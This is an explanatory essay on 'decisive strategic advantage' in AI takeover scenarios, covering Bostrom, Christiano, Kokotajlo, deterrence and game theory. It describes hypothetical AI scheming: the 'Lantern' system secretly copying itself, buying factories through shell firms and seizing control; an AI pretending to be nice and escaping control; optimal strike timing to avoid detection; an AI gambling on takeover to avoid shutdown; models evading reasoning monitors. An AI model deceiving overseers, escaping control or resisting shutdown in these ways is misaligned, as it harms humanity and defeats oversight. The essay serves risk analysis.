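# Decisive strategic advantage as the endpoint of an AI takeover

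## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the stages of a takeover

An AI takeover is a process in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. Writers on the risk often describe its critical moment as the point when one party gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it has become so much stronger than all the others that it could rule the world. This party, called the "holder" here, can be an AI system, a state, a company or a coalition.

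The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what may happen if machines surpass humans in general intelligence. By his definition, a project has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The idea is older than the phrase. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that covers the term's history, finds a close analogue in the first years of the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. In AI, the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine builds a smarter successor. The phrase has since entered policy debate. *The three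 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists among the main schools of thought the belief that sufficiently advanced AI will produce new weapons and defences that amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether one project could dictate the future

Bostrom needed the term to ask whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future", as Katja Grace (2014) puts it in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group. This question divides into whether any project will attain a decisive strategic advantage and whether that project will use it to form a "singleton", a term explained below.

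On this account, whether anyone attains the advantage depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. How much such a gap matters depends on the speed of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A lead of a few months is enough to finish before anyone else starts if the climb takes weeks, but it hardly matters if the climb takes decades. Even a rival that starts before the leader has finished may be too late, because progress accelerates during the climb and a small difference in starting dates can become a very large difference in ability. Leaked ideas, regulation and expropriation also affect the gap.

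In a dissent he contributed to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a gap of the necessary size is unlikely. He said that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He added in the comments that even this jump would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output.

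"Singleton" is the older of Bostrom's two terms. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition depends on the domain, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

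Many very different arrangements would count as singletons. Bostrom mentions a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, which might stay so far in the background that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A singleton could also form without a conqueror, if every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another. Bostrom briefly describes the takeover route, in which an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then uses its superiority to stop others from catching up.

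### Stronger than whom?

Whether a machine or weapon gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the holder may also have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

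Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) tries to put rough numbers on this using the Elo system, which rates the strength of chess players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that the Axis powers of 1941 were some 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them about a 15% chance of winning. He then imagined sending the whole of Germany in 1939 back to 1910, and put it roughly 400 points above the entire world of that year. These are guesses by someone who says he is no historian, and a 9% chance of losing is high for an advantage called decisive. But the naval history he cites also suggests that a technological lead can bring a large military advantage. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets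 of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves made obsolete by newer ships a decade or so later.

He concluded from such cases that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world at several moments since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake in what he built on this, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had assumed that a project which enters the fast period three years ahead could fairly easily stay three years ahead. If the world produces *r* new ideas a year, a 30-year lead is a private stock of 30*r* ideas. When the pace rises tenfold, the stock needed to win is still 30*r* ideas, but it takes three years to build instead of 30. A project that starts with a three-year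 lead at the old pace has only 3*r* ideas, which its rivals can match in less than four months at the new pace. If every project kept all its discoveries private, the leader's own progress would speed up enough to preserve its three-year lead. If the leader takes nine-tenths of its new ideas from public research, as Kokotajlo supposes for illustration, most of the lead disappears.

That makes the advantage harder to get when progress is widely shared, but it doesn't settle who might get it. The same review quotes Christiano agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. His doubts are about smaller organizations, such as companies.

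*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) narrows Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage by requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Takahashi argues that a slight edge in prediction and reaction time would not be enough for this. The computation needed for many prediction problems grows much faster than the number of variables. Suppose each further move that a system looks ahead doubles the computation. A system with a thousand times its rival's computing power can then look only about ten moves further ahead, so the leader needs orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. Takahashi adds that a party that gains a temporary lead by chance could turn it into a decisive one before the others catch up.

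Nuclear weapons are the hardest part of the comparison today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that because "advantage is necessarily relative", even a superintelligent AI would give a state no decisive military advantage unless it undermined other nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation credibly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's infrastructure would bring sweeping gains but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" on power would upend the nuclear balance and let one state decide its rivals' fate. Only the second level comes close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

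The holder of a decisive strategic advantage has to be able to act as a unit. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than all of humanity and still not hold such an advantage, because different people control different copies. She regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

### Five stages

It is convenient to divide a takeover into the following stages, which run from the first secret steps to the taker's control of the world.

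1. Preparation. The future holder gathers capability, resources and allies, usually while hiding what they are for.
2. Possession of the advantage. Its strength relative to everyone else reaches the level in Bostrom's definition.
3. Attempt. It openly uses the advantage to seize control, and may fail.
4. Consolidation. After a first victory it removes the resistance that remains. For a conquered territory, another word for this is pacification.
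5. Realized control. Across the whole domain in question, people in fact obey its decisions or cannot resist them.

*Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of Grace's reading group, sets out Bostrom's four phases of a takeover by an AI system. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful in improving itself. In the second phase, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which causes an intelligence explosion. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

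Three of Bostrom's four phases come before the AI acts openly, and the fourth covers everything from then on. This division is useful for understanding how an AI could get into a position to win, but the last phase is too coarse to identify when it has won. The five stages split that phase into attempt, consolidation and realized control.

It is not obvious in which of the four phases the AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might do so at the end of covert preparation, but it might also do so earlier. Bostrom uses "superpowers" to mean abilities, such as hacking, strategizing and social manipulation, that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. The AI may acquire these during the intelligence explosion, in which case it might have the advantage before making any specific preparations.

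The five stages can overlap or come in a different order. A taker may be consolidating its hold on one continent while its attempt on another is still in doubt. Takahashi describes one route in which an agent secures its position by gaining control of most of the world's computing resources, so a large seizure comes first and produces the decisive advantage. The attempt may also involve no fighting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether a project could reach its advantage by persuasion and propaganda alone, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that the threat of using a weapon everybody knows about may be enough to make the others back down.

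A takeover can stop at any stage too. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes how the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, could in theory have used its monopoly to make itself an unchallengeable world government. It made no such attempt, and in 1949 the Soviet Union built a bomb. The American bombs were as destructive as before, but the monopoly had gone. (Whether the early American arsenal would really have been enough is open to doubt. One commenter on Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of far more than a few cities in 1941 and 1942.)

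The point of no return, after which a specified group can no longer do much to prevent the outcome, can come at any of the five stages.

To make the dates easier to see, suppose a shipping company uses an AI system called Lantern to run its freight.

Preparation begins on 4 March 2041, when Lantern starts copying itself to servers that the company doesn't know about and buying robot factories through shell firms. On 10 June 2042 it finishes a cyberweapon that can disable the command network of every army on Earth, including nuclear forces, and it has enough drones to hold whatever it seizes. From that day it could defeat any coalition, but nobody else knows this. It makes its attempt on 1 September 2042, disabling the networks and demanding obedience from every government. The last major government gives in on 19 September. Consolidation then begins, because several mountain provinces, a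 naval squadron and the operators of a rival AI in a sealed data centre ignore the surrender. The last of them stops resisting on 20 May 2044, and from then on Lantern has realized control.

Writers use "decisive strategic advantage" both for the ability to take over the world and for something that sounds more like the end of a takeover. In the first sense, Lantern seems to have gained the advantage on 10 June 2042, when governments were still collecting taxes and commanding their armies, and nobody had yet received an order from Lantern. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* presents the advantage as the "end state" that a nation racing to superintelligence might have in mind, and glosses it as enough military superiority "to effectively take over the world". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain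 that position indefinitely, a standard that Lantern might not have met until the holdouts were gone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't use the phrase, but describes the risk of takeover as AI that is misaligned with humanity and "able to overpower" it, which also fits the June date.

The candidate dates for the end of the takeover span almost two years. If it ends on 10 June 2042, it ends twelve weeks before anyone is attacked, and the attempt could still fail or never happen. If it ends on 20 May 2044, a writer who says it ended with a decisive strategic advantage is using "advantage" to mean a completed victory. Which stage does such a writer mean, and does the choice affect anything important, such as what a forecaster is predicting or how long people still have to resist?

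## Whether the term names a capability or an achieved result

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what a project could do, so a project can have one even if it dominates nobody. His book also discusses the step from the advantage to a singleton under a separate heading, which suggests that he considers the two distinct. On this capability reading, Lantern had the advantage before it attacked anyone. On the result reading, the phrase means that somebody already dominates.

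Kokotajlo states the capability reading most plainly in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He writes that an advantage means one faction at some point has the ability to take over the world, not that any faction does so. The faction might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail through bad luck. If a faction can have the advantage, make a competent attempt and still lose, then "sufficient" can't mean certain to work.

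Writers seldom explicitly define a decisive strategic advantage as an achieved result, but they sometimes use the term that way. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a world of gradual but very fast progress would contain an AI project "with the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage, if they so choose". If the advantage is itself an ability, the phrase describes an ability to gain an ability, and the project is choosing whether to gain it rather than whether to use it. The sentence makes better sense if the advantage is what the project gets by acting.

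*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS of how states might deter each other from building artificial superintelligence, comes closer to treating the term as an achieved result. It describes the advantage as "a position of unrivaled dominance on the world stage", in which one side far outclasses its competitors militarily. But in the same passage, the leading side goes on to interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build up its own economic and industrial strength, so its victory is not yet complete. The definition is ambiguous partly because "dominance" can mean either outclassing other powers or commanding them.

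Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", that is, from a world with no government above the states to a world with a ruler. The word "could" makes the advantage a capability, which the state might then use to establish the hierarchy.

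Much of the argument about AI takeover depends on whether a writer uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an achieved result or a capability. If it means a result, the claim that the takeover is settled once somebody has a decisive strategic advantage is true by definition, and so uninformative. If it means a capability, the same claim is a prediction about what the holder will do and how well it will go, and it could be false.

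### A power that its owner would never use

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale takes a position between the two readings. He notes that Bostrom carefully separated having the advantage from being willing to use it, which he thinks was a mistake. By Pimpale's definition, the holder must have both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop.

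Pimpale argues for including will with the example of a bioweapon that kills 99% of humans and spares a select few who are immune. A rogue terrorist group might find this acceptable, but a democratic nation would never use such a weapon, even in retaliation. So, Pimpale says, the weapon could give a decisive strategic advantage to the terrorists but not to the democracy. This is partly right, because nobody has to give in to a threat that everyone knows is empty.

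Never needing to use a power is different from being unwilling to use it. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after their owner reveals them, from covert ones, which don't. The American nuclear arsenal is public, while a secret drone swarm in an AI laboratory is covert because the state could neutralize it if it knew about it. A public weapon could therefore bring its owner world domination without being fired, provided that others believe the owner would use it.

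Pimpale's proposal makes a decisive strategic advantage depend on will, which can change in an afternoon. Suppose the democracy has built the bioweapon as a by-product of defensive research, and a general who would gladly use it then seizes power. On Pimpale's definition, the country acquires a decisive strategic advantage at the coup, even though its stockpile has not changed. On the capability reading, it had the advantage once it built the weapon, and anyone worried about the weapon would have wanted to know before the coup.

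A forecaster needs to estimate both ability and will, and has good reason to estimate them separately. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of getting the ability to take over the world, a 20% chance of trying if it has the ability, and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a takeover by this project is then 9%. Someone who combines the first two numbers into one "chance of an advantage" gets 10%, and can no longer see that the risk is low mainly because the project is unlikely to try, which could change under new leadership.

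Some unwillingness, however, is inability. If a president is ready to release the bioweapon but the officers who would have to do it refuse, the state can't release it. When the holder consists of many people, the refusal of some limits what the whole can do, so part of what Pimpale counts as will is a matter of ability. A single AI system with one set of goals has no officers who could refuse, so it still has its power even if it is unwilling to use it.

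Pimpale also replaces world domination in the definition with the ability to halt rivals' technological progress. He expects several AI projects to advance at the same time, over months or years. He argues that in such a world, an actor that can permanently stop its rivals' progress while continuing its own will eventually dominate. He can test whether a particular weapon would give an actor this ability, which is hard to do with "complete world domination".

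"Eventually" may be a long time. Suppose the frozen rivals are together ten times as strong as the actor that froze them, and its strength grows by 20% a year. The actor will need almost 13 years to match them. Meanwhile, the rivals still have all the weapons they had when the freeze began, including nuclear missiles. Pimpale deals with nuclear weapons in a separate requirement. Under mutual assured destruction, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still launch a devastating second strike. For this to work, leaders must be able and willing to order the strike, the weapons must survive, and the damage must matter to the attacker. A decisive strategic advantage has to defeat at least one of these conditions, for instance by killing the leaders, destroying the missiles and submarines, or sheltering the attacker's own population. An actor that only sabotaged every rival laboratory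 would stop its rivals' progress without defeating any of these conditions.

Other writers treat halting rivals as one possible use of the advantage. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the holder could stop all other AI programs by threat or force, then promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Kokotajlo imagined a human project that has made its AI safe and, instead of taking over the world, helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects. That project has the advantage under Bostrom's definition but leaves most of it unused, whereas under Pimpale's it is using the advantage in full.

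Pimpale accepts the implication, saying that an enforceable treaty creating a "CERN for AI", a joint research centre with strong punishments for countries that defect, would give a decisive strategic advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge. But the treaty might not let those leaders set a tax or move a border anywhere, as a singleton in Bostrom's sense could. Pimpale's test reasonably identifies who is likely to prevail, but an actor can pass it long before ruling anyone.

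### How sure the win has to be

If the advantage is a capability, "sufficient" could mean either that the holder is certain to win if it tries, or only that it would probably win.

A forced mate in chess is a clear case of the guaranteed kind. White has a forced mate in five when some line of play leads to checkmate within five moves whatever Black replies. White has not yet won, and may still overlook the line, run out of time or agree to a draw. Once White delivers checkmate, the game is over and the win is secure. A forced mate corresponds to the capability reading in its strictest form, and checkmate to the result reading. Good players often resign when they see a forced mate coming, because they trust their opponent to find it. Perhaps this is why it seems natural to treat a decisive strategic advantage as settling the outcome. A government has much less reason to trust that an AI will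 carry out every step of a takeover correctly, since nobody has done this before.

In game theory, the guaranteed kind of power goes by the name of alpha-effectivity. A group of players has this power over a set of outcomes if it can force the result to fall within the set, whatever everyone else does. *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014) credits the game theorist Hervé Moulin with a model of voting in which a coalition that can do this is "effective for" the set. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the condition in symbols, which in slightly simpler notation are:

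A coalition C can guarantee an outcome in the set X, written X ∈ E(C), if and only if its members have a joint strategy s such that the outcome o(s, t) is in X for every strategy t of the other players.

Here C is the group, X is a set of outcomes, E(C) is the collection of all the sets that C can force the outcome into, and o is the rule that turns everyone's choices into an outcome. If X is the set of futures in which C dominates the world, C has a guaranteed advantage when X belongs to E(C). The order of the two conditions matters because C has to settle on a single strategy that will work whatever the others do.

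An attacker can be likely to win without being guaranteed to. Suppose a rival has one nuclear submarine, which it can hide in any of ten areas of sea, and the attacker can search and strike nine of them at once. If both sides choose at random, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9, but success isn't guaranteed because the submarine could be in the tenth area. The attacker would have a guarantee if it could search and strike all ten areas at once.

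The rival in this example can't guarantee its own survival either, since any hiding place could be among the nine areas chosen. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017), a paper on checking a game-theory proof by computer, has a similar game with three outcomes, X, Y and Z. The first player can't force the result to be X or Y, and the second can't force it to be Z. So even if the leader lacks a guaranteed win, everyone else may be unable to guarantee stopping it.

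If the attacker learns where the submarine is before striking, its probable win becomes certain, and a single strike force is enough. Game theorists use the term "beta-effectivity" for the power to reach an outcome when one can choose a reply after learning the others' strategy. This is one reason some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss worry that AI might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, answers that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

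Two rivals can't both have a guaranteed advantage over each other. If one could force a world that it rules, and the other could force a world that the first does not rule, the first would both rule and not rule if they used these strategies at once. But both rivals can have a strategy that would probably win. Suppose each of two states would defeat the other nine times out of ten if it struck first. If a 0.9 probability of winning is enough for a decisive strategic advantage, both states have one at the same time. It is strange to call such an advantage decisive, and the situation is very dangerous. Neither state has a guaranteed win, because a guaranteed strategy would have to work even if the opponent struck first. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

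Kokotajlo's chess ratings, described in the previous section, give only a probability of winning. Under the Elo formula, a player needs a lead of *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points to win with probability *p*. The lead is about 382 points for a probability of 0.9 and about 798 for 0.99, and no finite lead makes a win certain.

A timetable with invented numbers shows most clearly how much the choice of threshold matters. An AI system is gaining strength in secret. A takeover attempt begun at month 0 would have a 0.2 chance of success, and that chance rises by 0.1 for each month the system waits. An attempt takes six months, and the system begins one at month 7.

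| What counts as having the advantage | Date |
|---|---|
| An attempt would succeed half the time | Month 3 |
| An attempt would succeed nine times out of ten | Month 7 |
| An attempt would be certain to succeed | Month 8 |
| The system has taken control, if the attempt works | Month 13 |

Two people could agree on every fact in this story and still disagree by four months about when the system gained its advantage, because one uses a threshold of 0.5 and the other uses 0.9. Someone who uses the result reading would give a date another six months later, and in one case out of ten would have no date to give.

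The system might also act before it reaches the higher bar. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month, until the attempt begins, that someone discovers the plan and stops it. If the system waits until month 7, it has only about a 21% chance of getting that far undetected and a 19% chance of succeeding overall. If it starts at month 2 or 3, its overall chance is 26%, the best available. Pimpale expects real actors to behave in much the same way, because someone willing to use a decisive strategic advantage would have a strong reason to take the first workable one, since competitors might catch up during any delay.

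Nobody in such a situation would know the figures in the table. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack might leave a state weaker than it knows. Two sides could each go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. A threshold of 0.9 could refer to the holder's real chance of winning, its own estimate of that chance, or its rivals' estimate, and the three may differ widely.

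The closest published assessments of present AI systems concern whether they could escape human control, a lower bar than decisive strategic advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that these capabilities were insufficient for loss of control. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's later safety documentation, reports that the company found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

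### Who counts as one actor, and what it has to be able to do

An ability belongs to somebody, so whether anyone has the advantage can depend on who counts as a single actor. Grace makes this point about copies of an AI program that different people control. She also describes a company that sells many organizations versions of its AI adapted to their goals. She says the company's AI has then, in a sense, taken over the world, but the agents involved act on behalf of much of society.

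The formal definition makes the problem worse. A group can force any outcome that a smaller group within it can force, and everyone together can bring about any possible outcome. If any collection of people and machines can hold a decisive strategic advantage, then the group containing all people and machines always has one.

Kokotajlo faced this question when he considered the objection that other countries would unite against a leader. He replied that a successful coalition could be seen as "just another project", so one project could still get the advantage. He then asked whether the entire world economy counts as a project with a decisive strategic advantage today. "Well, maybe", he answered, but that description felt much less accurate to him, because almost everyone is part of the economy, while only a few people would control even a broad coalition.

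It seems reasonable to require that the members of a group be able to agree on a joint strategy and carry it out. In theory, a thousand copies of an AI system that work for a thousand competing firms might be able to force a great deal, but in practice they would have that ability only when they could act together. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes a takeover of this kind, in which powerful AI systems decide that the time has come to defect, form a new coalition and overturn the old order, as in a coup or a revolution. In that story the systems already have their capabilities, and the advantage appears when they agree to act together, without any new invention.

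The holder also has to be capable of domination, which the EA Forum's entry on the term says may be much harder than being able to threaten destruction. One possible reason is that an actor needs only one method of destruction to work, but may have to succeed at many tasks to dominate the world. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor can try ten independent ways of destroying civilization, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. Suppose also that domination requires success at ten independent tasks, such as disabling the missiles, holding the ports and keeping the power stations running. Even with a 95% chance at each task, the actor will succeed at all ten only 60% of the time.

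An AI that destroyed both human civilization and itself would have caused about the worst catastrophe imaginable, yet it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. An argument that no AI will gain such an advantage is therefore no reason for comfort.

A large but narrow advantage may also fall short, because a takeover requires doing many things well. A reader of Grace's summary imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI with superhuman skill at hacking, understanding business documents and trading. The AI gains a decisive lead in the markets, but other traders notice, and an insider-trading investigation begins before it has had time to learn how to run a worldwide force of robots or influence politicians. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review similarly distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single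 important capability. A tall advantage would be enough for domination only if the holder could use it to get everything else it needed before others responded. Superhuman hacking might make that possible, but superhuman trading probably would not.

### How large a lead would be enough

The size of the lead that a holder needs depends on its rivals, and the best-known estimates of it measure different things. Christiano's estimate, as Grace summarizes it, is about output. A 10,000-fold rise in productivity would turn a billion-dollar project into the equivalent of a ten-trillion-dollar one, which was about an eighth of world output at the time. He noted that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that a small group would not keep its technology to itself for long, because a technology is more useful the more widely its owner can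 deploy it, so the group will usually do better to sell or lease it to society at large. In wartime the group might fear helping an enemy, but he expected that coalitions would then form and share technology until at most a handful of factions were left.

A reader replied that a project does not have to outproduce the whole world and might only need to match a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world economy creates it. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

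He saw one realistic way for a small group to win, which was that the importance of different resources might change abruptly. For example, if the capacity to do AI research went from a small part of what matters in the world to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this "not too likely", but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

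The two sides disagree partly about how abrupt progress will be and partly about what counts as enough for a takeover. Economic output is a sensible measure for a long war decided by production, but it matters much less for an attack like Lantern's, which disables every army's command network before factory output can affect the fighting. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested treating economic strength as an upper limit on what a takeover requires. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably take over by direct military force, regardless of how persuasive it was. It is unknown how much less than half might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that he would rather list the skills that could bring a faction to power and find a way to measure each.

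His own estimate called for a lead equivalent to 30 years in the industrial era. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He says that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

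Kokotajlo also needed a reason to think that a project could keep its lead. A single project leaks much less than a whole economy. England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise over several decades. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still took four more years to make its own. He expected that if research became much faster, leaks would become only a little more frequent, so a rival would steal a smaller share of what the leader knew.

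The mistake Kokotajlo later found, described in the previous section, was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a project has three private ideas when the field produces one idea a year, which puts it three years ahead. By the time the field produces ten ideas a year, the project has doubled its lead to six ideas, but its rivals could now catch up in about seven months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

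He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He thought such a corporation would not have to fight the United States, because it could take over the government from within by lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He also admitted in the comments that his model was "a bit janky". He had assumed that a lead in time gives a project the advantage, and then guessed how far the necessary lead would shrink. He thought a model based on the lead in ideas would probably be better.

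If Kokotajlo's correction is right, a project can lose a decisive strategic advantage even while its technology improves every month. It might be far enough ahead to take over the world in January but not in June, because everyone else has sped up. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. A project that didn't act in time would have had the advantage for a few months without governing anyone, and the rest of the world might never find out.

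## Why holding the advantage may not lead to control

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could take over the world but may still never control it. It has to want to use its advantage, be sure enough that it has one, succeed in the attempt, and then govern the world. Rivals may also wreck the project before it becomes strong enough to try.

### Why a holder might not want to use it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several reasons a human organization with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton, then considers whether those reasons would also apply to an AI.

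People and governments usually value each extra unit of a resource less than the one before. Bostrom observes that a person will typically not bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and that a state will not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. In both bets, the average outcome equals what the gambler already has, so someone who valued money or land in proportion to the amount would be indifferent, and would take the bet at slightly better odds. Bostrom says an AI's goals could be proportional in this way, which might make it more willing to take risks for a chance of controlling the world.

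Suppose a holder has 20% of the world's resources, and a takeover attempt would leave it with everything if it won and nothing if it lost. A holder that values resources in proportion to their amount compares *p* × 1 with 0.2, where *p* is its chance of winning, so it attempts a takeover if *p* is above 0.2. A holder that values the square root of its resources compares *p* × √1 with √0.2, so it needs a chance above about 0.45. A holder that values the logarithm of its resources would never gamble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any chance of ending with nothing would outweigh the possible gain.

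The threshold also depends on the holder's situation, as these variations on the example show.

| Situation | Lowest acceptable chance, if value is proportional | Lowest acceptable chance, if value is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| It has 20% and expects to keep it | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| It has 20%, but winning would destroy half of everything | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| It has 20%, but expects to fall to 5% if it does nothing | 0.05 | 0.22 |
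| It has 1% and expects to keep it | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A cautious holder that expects to decline will accept nearly the same odds as a bold one that feels secure (0.22 and 0.20, respectively). An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it has almost nothing to lose, so it might gamble on poor odds even if its goals had diminishing returns. So Bostrom's contrast between human and artificial preferences is only part of the reason to expect an AI to be less restrained.

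Human decision makers also may not be trying to maximize anything. Bostrom mentions people who are satisfied once things are good enough, people who refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, and people who mostly act out a role or an identity. A government might pass up a very good chance of ruling the world because it refuses to conquer others, but an AI need not have any such rule.

Uncertainty about the outcome strengthens these inhibitions. Even revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and this makes people hesitate before doing something irreversible and unprecedented. A superintelligence might predict the results better and so have less reason to hesitate.

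Unlike an AI that is a single unified agent, a group also has to worry about its own members. Suppose a hundred people control a project, and sixty of them could seize power and shut out the other forty. Bostrom asks what would then stop thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five from shutting out the other fifteen. If each conspirator is equally likely to survive these purges, a member of the original sixty has only a one-in-three chance of being among the final twenty, and may well prefer to leave the existing rules alone.

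*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give the few people who control it unprecedented power at home. They would need far fewer collaborators than past conspirators did, and so would have fewer to fear, which might remove the danger from collaborators for people, too.

Finally, a takeover may do too much harm to be worthwhile. A nuclear world war would have been ruinous even for a country that was certain to win it. But Bostrom argues that the harm shrinks as the advantage grows. He imagines one nation that could safely disarm every other nation by pressing a button, without hurting anybody, and another that could use extremely effective propaganda to persuade most of the world's people to lay down their arms. Either would find a takeover much more tempting than the United States did in the 1940s.

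Oscar Delaney's IAPS analysis distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming strategic advantage". A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. A state with an overwhelming advantage can also achieve them with negligible losses of its own. The United States might have a decisive advantage over China and still leave it alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from explosive growth at home, end profitable trade and perhaps put some American cities at risk.

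Bostrom shows that an AI could lack the usual human inhibitions, but not that it would. Much depends on the goals its developers give it, intentionally or not. An AI that wanted a modest amount of something and already had it would gain little from owning the world, although it might still want to control the world to protect what it had.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's historical example of a power that held back from taking control is the United States during its nuclear monopoly. He says the country may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one, but he calls the case only "vaguely analogous" to that of AI.

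According to declassified American figures, the United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, so it built most of the arsenal in the last year of its monopoly. Under the aggressive plan that Bostrom describes, the United States would first have made an all-out effort to build more weapons. It would then have threatened, and if necessary carried out, a first strike to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme.

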